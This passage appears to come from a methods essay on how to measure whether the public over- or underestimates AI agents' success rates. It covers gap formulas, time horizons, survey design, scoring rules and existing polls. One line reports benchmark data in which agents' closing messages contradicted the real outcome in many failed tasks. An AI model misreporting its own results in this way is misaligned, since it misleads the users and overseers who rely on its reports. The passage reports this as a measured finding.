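A negative gap again means underestimation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the same comparison in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. A worker who overestimates the AI tends to rely on it too much. One who underestimates it does more by hand, which loses some of the AI's benefit but also prevents some harmful delegation.

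The subtraction only makes sense if b and m refer to the same system, scaffold, budget, task, standard of success and date. If someone expects Claude Opus 4.5 to succeed on half the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, their guess is 4 percentage points too high for the model in a standard scaffold and 5 points too low for the same model in Claude Code.

The standard of success can matter even more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. It scores each result against the original instruction and also has the simulated user rate it from 1 to 5. In 646 cases where an agent fully completed the task, the simulated users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time and a 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. They were also satisfied with some results that scored as failures. In 138 cases, an agent lost credit for correctly stopping when the user asked it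 to, and the simulated users judged 62% of those tasks done. Real people might rate the same work differently, but a survey has to specify which standard it uses.

### Averaging over tasks and people

A survey needs many tasks, and researchers can average the gaps in two ways. With n tasks:

average signed gap = (1/n) × Σ(bᵢ − mᵢ)

average absolute gap = (1/n) × Σ|bᵢ − mᵢ|

The signed gap shows whether people expect too much or too little overall, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The absolute gap treats every error as positive, so it shows how far off a typical guess is.

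The signed gap can be small even when people misjudge easy and hard tasks, as the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, and it solved about 82%, so the signed gap was only −2 points. But they expected its success rate to fall from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, when it hardly varied with difficulty. Their estimates were roughly 8 points too high for the easiest problems and 17 points too low for the hardest. Errors like these would be tolerable for a manager estimating how many of next month's tasks an agent will finish, but not for someone choosing which tasks to give it.

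Overestimates and underestimates by different people can also cancel out in an average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") studied how people use an AI's advice about whether someone in a picture is over 21. One group received extra information about the AI. The two groups' average beliefs about its accuracy were almost identical, at 68.2% and 67.0%, but the average absolute error was 13.8 points in the informed group and 18.4 in the other. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's absolute error before averaging, or they will miss improvements like this one.

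Testing an agent too few times makes the absolute gap look larger than it is. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50% and testers run it ten times, the measured rate will be off by about 12 percentage points on average, so someone who correctly answers 50% will seem wrong by that much. With 100 runs, the average error falls to 4 points. Dreyfuss and Raux ran ChatGPT once on each problem, which is enough to estimate its average success rate over 414 problems but not to reliably estimate its rate on any single one.

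### Measuring the gap in months

A second measure expresses the gap as time. It compares the time horizon people believe in with the measured one, using the horizon's doubling time, D:

time gap = D × log₂(believed horizon / measured horizon)

Suppose, as an invented example, that people think an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and testers measure 8 hours. That is 16 times as long, or four doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the pace METR found in November 2026, the time gap is −14.4 months. The belief would have been right about 14 months earlier if horizons had grown at that pace throughout. At seven months per doubling, the pace from 2019 to 2025, the same belief would be 28 months out of date, so anyone who reports a time gap should also give the doubling time.

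The time gap has an advantage over a gap in percentage points, which depends so heavily on task length that a researcher could make the same beliefs look almost right or badly wrong by choosing different tasks. With the same invented figures, and assuming that both the believed and the measured success rates fall as steeply with task length as GPT-5's did, people would expect 24.4% success on a two-hour task and the agent would achieve 75.6%, a gap of about −51 points. The gap would be −5 points on a one-minute task and −14 on a 64-hour task.

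Few people know what a time horizon is, but researchers can ask about it indirectly, by giving a task length and asking for a success rate or by giving a success rate and asking for a task length. Dreksler and colleagues used both formats to ask when AI would have experiences. Some people gave a probability for a fixed year, and others gave a year for a fixed probability. The median forecasts didn't differ significantly between the two formats, but people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". A survey about agents should therefore let people answer that an agent would usually fail even the shortest task.

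### One belief, two directions

Suppose people think the best agents can finish an eight-hour task half the time. The best public models had a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks with checkable answers, so this belief seems too low. But OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, which makes the same belief seem too high.

The table compares the two yardsticks on a 2.8-hour task, roughly the middle of OpenAI's range. It uses GPT-5's slope to convert the believed horizon and METR's horizon into success rates. Each time gap is based on that yardstick's own doubling time, which is 3.6 months for METR's tasks and about five months for OpenAI's.

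| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's delegated work |
|---|---|---|
| Believed success rate (invented) | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate from the data | 86% | 46% |
| Gap | −16 points | +24 points |
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Time gap | −6 months | +9 months |

The same survey answers could show public belief six months behind AI capability or nine months ahead of it, depending on whether they are compared with METR's figure or OpenAI's. METR's figure is the better guide for someone with a well-defined task that a program can check. OpenAI's is better for someone who wants to hand over ordinary research requests without helping. Researchers should choose which figure to use, and publish that choice, before they collect answers.

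### A proposed study

No published study follows the plan below. It is a proposal that combines methods from several experiments with some new steps.

1. Draw about 60 tasks at random from lists of what people do in many occupations, ranging from ten minutes to several days of work. Do this before anyone knows how agents perform on them, and record how common each task is so that common ones can count for more in the averages.
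2. Describe each task in plain words. For example: "An AI program gets 40 receipts, a company's expense rules and a blank claim form. It works alone for up to an hour. Out of 100 tries, how many times would it produce a claim that an accountant would accept without changes?"
3. Name the product, its price and the tools it can use. Ask a random half of the sample about a paid agent and the other half about a free chatbot, and test both systems.
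4. Recruit a representative sample by random selection, including people who never use AI.
5. Pay people more for more accurate guesses.
6. After the guesses, ask which AI products people have used, whether they paid for them and whether they have ever left one to finish a task alone.
7. In the same week, run each system 20 times on every task. Have two people who do that kind of work grade each result without knowing which system produced it.
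8. Show some respondents an agent at work, then ask everyone to guess again.

The third step would directly test Karpathy's argument that people judge all AI by the free version. If they do, the two halves of the sample will give similar answers even though the paid agent does much better. If people know that the paid agent is better, the two halves will give different answers.

Plain wording matters because few people know the technical terms. In April 2026, YouGov found that only 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who used AI daily, correctly identified "LLM", the abbreviation for large language model.

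A representative sample matters because people who volunteer for online surveys may use AI more than most. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of US adults don't use AI chatbots. If 3,000 people each judged ten of 60 tasks, each task would get 500 guesses, with a margin of error of about 2 points if guesses vary as much as they did in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. Splitting the sample between two systems would raise the margin to nearly 3 points.

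Researchers could base the reward on the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses to test how well language models judge their own answers. The score for one guess is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Someone who believes that an agent has a 70% chance of success and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30 and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, so an honest answer earns the highest expected reward.

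A simpler payment rule can distort the answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people about ten cents for each prediction within 10% of a chatbot's average choice. Under that rule, a person does best by naming the most likely result. Someone who thinks an agent will either always succeed or always fail, but can't tell which, would answer close to 0% or 100% even though their average expectation is 50%. Dreyfuss and Raux used a more complex rule that rewards honest probabilities, explained it in simple terms and put the details behind a button.

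Rewards also tempt people to look up the answer or ask a chatbot. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 11% of participants copied text from the page at least once. Showing the questions as images, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, makes copying harder.

What people say about their own use of AI also needs checking. Yu and colleagues found that on five simple tasks, 2.3% of people on average predicted they would use AI, but 21–54% of those who did the tasks chose to use it. Questions about specific tasks in the past week, or usage records that respondents agree to share, should be more reliable than questions about habits. Researchers also shouldn't assume regular users are better judges, since He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices more accurately.

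Graders need to inspect the result itself, because an agent's closing message can be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, the final reply contradicted the outcome in 45% of the failures to deliver information and 26% of the failures to carry out an action. Testing one system on 60 tasks, with 20 runs each, would produce 1,200 results to inspect. If two graders each spent half an hour on every result, at $75 an hour, the grading would cost $90,000, and the longest tasks would take each grader more than half an hour.

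### Asking again after people watch an agent

The last step would show whether experience makes beliefs more accurate. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned people before and after a reading task to find out whether describing AI in human terms changes how people think about it.

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered again. Some people read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what to show someone on sites such as Netflix. Both sets of articles came in an anthropomorphic and a neutral version. For example, the anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do",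 while the neutral one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic dangers from AI. The researchers kept the 815 responses from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

For each type of system, they calculated the effect of the language as follows:

effect = (after − before, anthropomorphic version) − (after − before, neutral version)

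If a rating rose by 0.3 points after the anthropomorphic version and by 0.2 after the neutral one (invented figures), the effect of the anthropomorphism would be 0.1 points. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes any change caused by answering twice or simply reading about AI.

The anthropomorphic language made little or no difference. With both types of system combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. The experiment tested only one session, so years of such language could still have a gradual effect.

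The warnings made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the evidence favoured no change in their combined answers about whether AI would equal or replace human workers. A text can therefore make people more worried about AI without changing how much human work they expect it to take over, although these questions were about the future, not today's agents.

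The result on safety testing is less certain than the one on society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they didn't subtract the change in a comparison group when they analysed the warnings. Some of the apparent shift may come from the change in questions. In a study of agents, everyone should judge the same tasks both times, and a comparison group should watch an unrelated video of the same length.

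Researchers should pick the recording at random from all the test runs, including failures, because showing only successes would exaggerate what the agent can do. They should also check whether each person's absolute gap shrinks, since raising expectations would make someone who already expected too much less accurate. It would also help to ask how confident people are. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites evidence that bad advice from an AI can cut people's accuracy to a third while doubling their confidence.

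One video may not change beliefs much. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Higher past success rates changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human.

### Problems with wording, tasks and timing

People can misread percentages. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gave each rate in two forms, such as "3/5 times, or 60%", and asked participants which range it fell in. A survey about agents could use the same check. Researchers should also publish the mean and the median, since a few extreme answers can shift the mean away from the median. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public for the probability that AI already had experiences, the median answer was 5% and the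 mean was 16%.

The word "AI" is also ambiguous. When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology the word first brought to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, 33% of Americans said AI could think better than the average person and 29% said it was worse at thinking. Some respondents may have disagreed only because they had different systems in mind.

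The choice of tasks can determine the result. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expect an AI that is good at one kind of task to be good at others, so their guesses will probably vary less between kinds of work than agents' success rates do. A survey about programming might therefore find that people underestimate agents, while one about planning weddings might find that they overestimate them. Even a random sample of tasks represents only the list it was drawn from.

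Results also go out of date quickly. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon quadruples in just over seven months. If researchers surveyed people in January and tested a new model in August, estimates that were exactly right in January would seem to be too low by a factor of about four.

The same problem affects surveys that score people against a fixed answer key. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scored 2,000 US adults on 16 questions about what AI can already do. It put 24% in a high-knowledge group, 61% in a moderate one and 15% in a low one. The key treated running a successful company as something AI couldn't yet do. Such an answer can become wrong within months, and a yes-or-no key also leaves out how often AI succeeds.

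A study should compare respondents' beliefs with a system they could have used on the day of the survey. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026, for example, came from an internal model that the public could not try. Beliefs about companies' unreleased models need a separate question, and outsiders usually can't check the answers.

### What existing studies have done

The table shows which of the main conditions each of four existing studies meets. The two experiments recruited participants through Prolific, and the two polls weighted their answers to match the US population.

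| Study | Represents US adults | Names the system | Tasks | Rewards accuracy | Tests the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux | No | Yes | 414 mathematics problems | Yes | Once per problem |
| He and colleagues | No | No | 10 economic decisions | Yes | 100 times per decision |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | No | 16 short items | None reported | No |
| YouGov, July 2026 | Yes | No | Broad kinds of thinking | None reported | No |

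Dreyfuss and Raux ran the study closest to the proposed one, and they also asked people to guess again after seeing one success or failure. But they tested GPT-3.5 on separate questions, so their results don't show what people believe about agents. He et al. measured which options a chatbot chose, but had no standard for judging whether those choices were successful.

None of the four tested an agent on a multi-step task. A polling company could name a system and describe a specific task at almost no extra cost, which would make its results much easier to interpret. Having professionals grade hundreds of new agent runs is expensive, and the work would need repeating because a new model can make the results obsolete within months.
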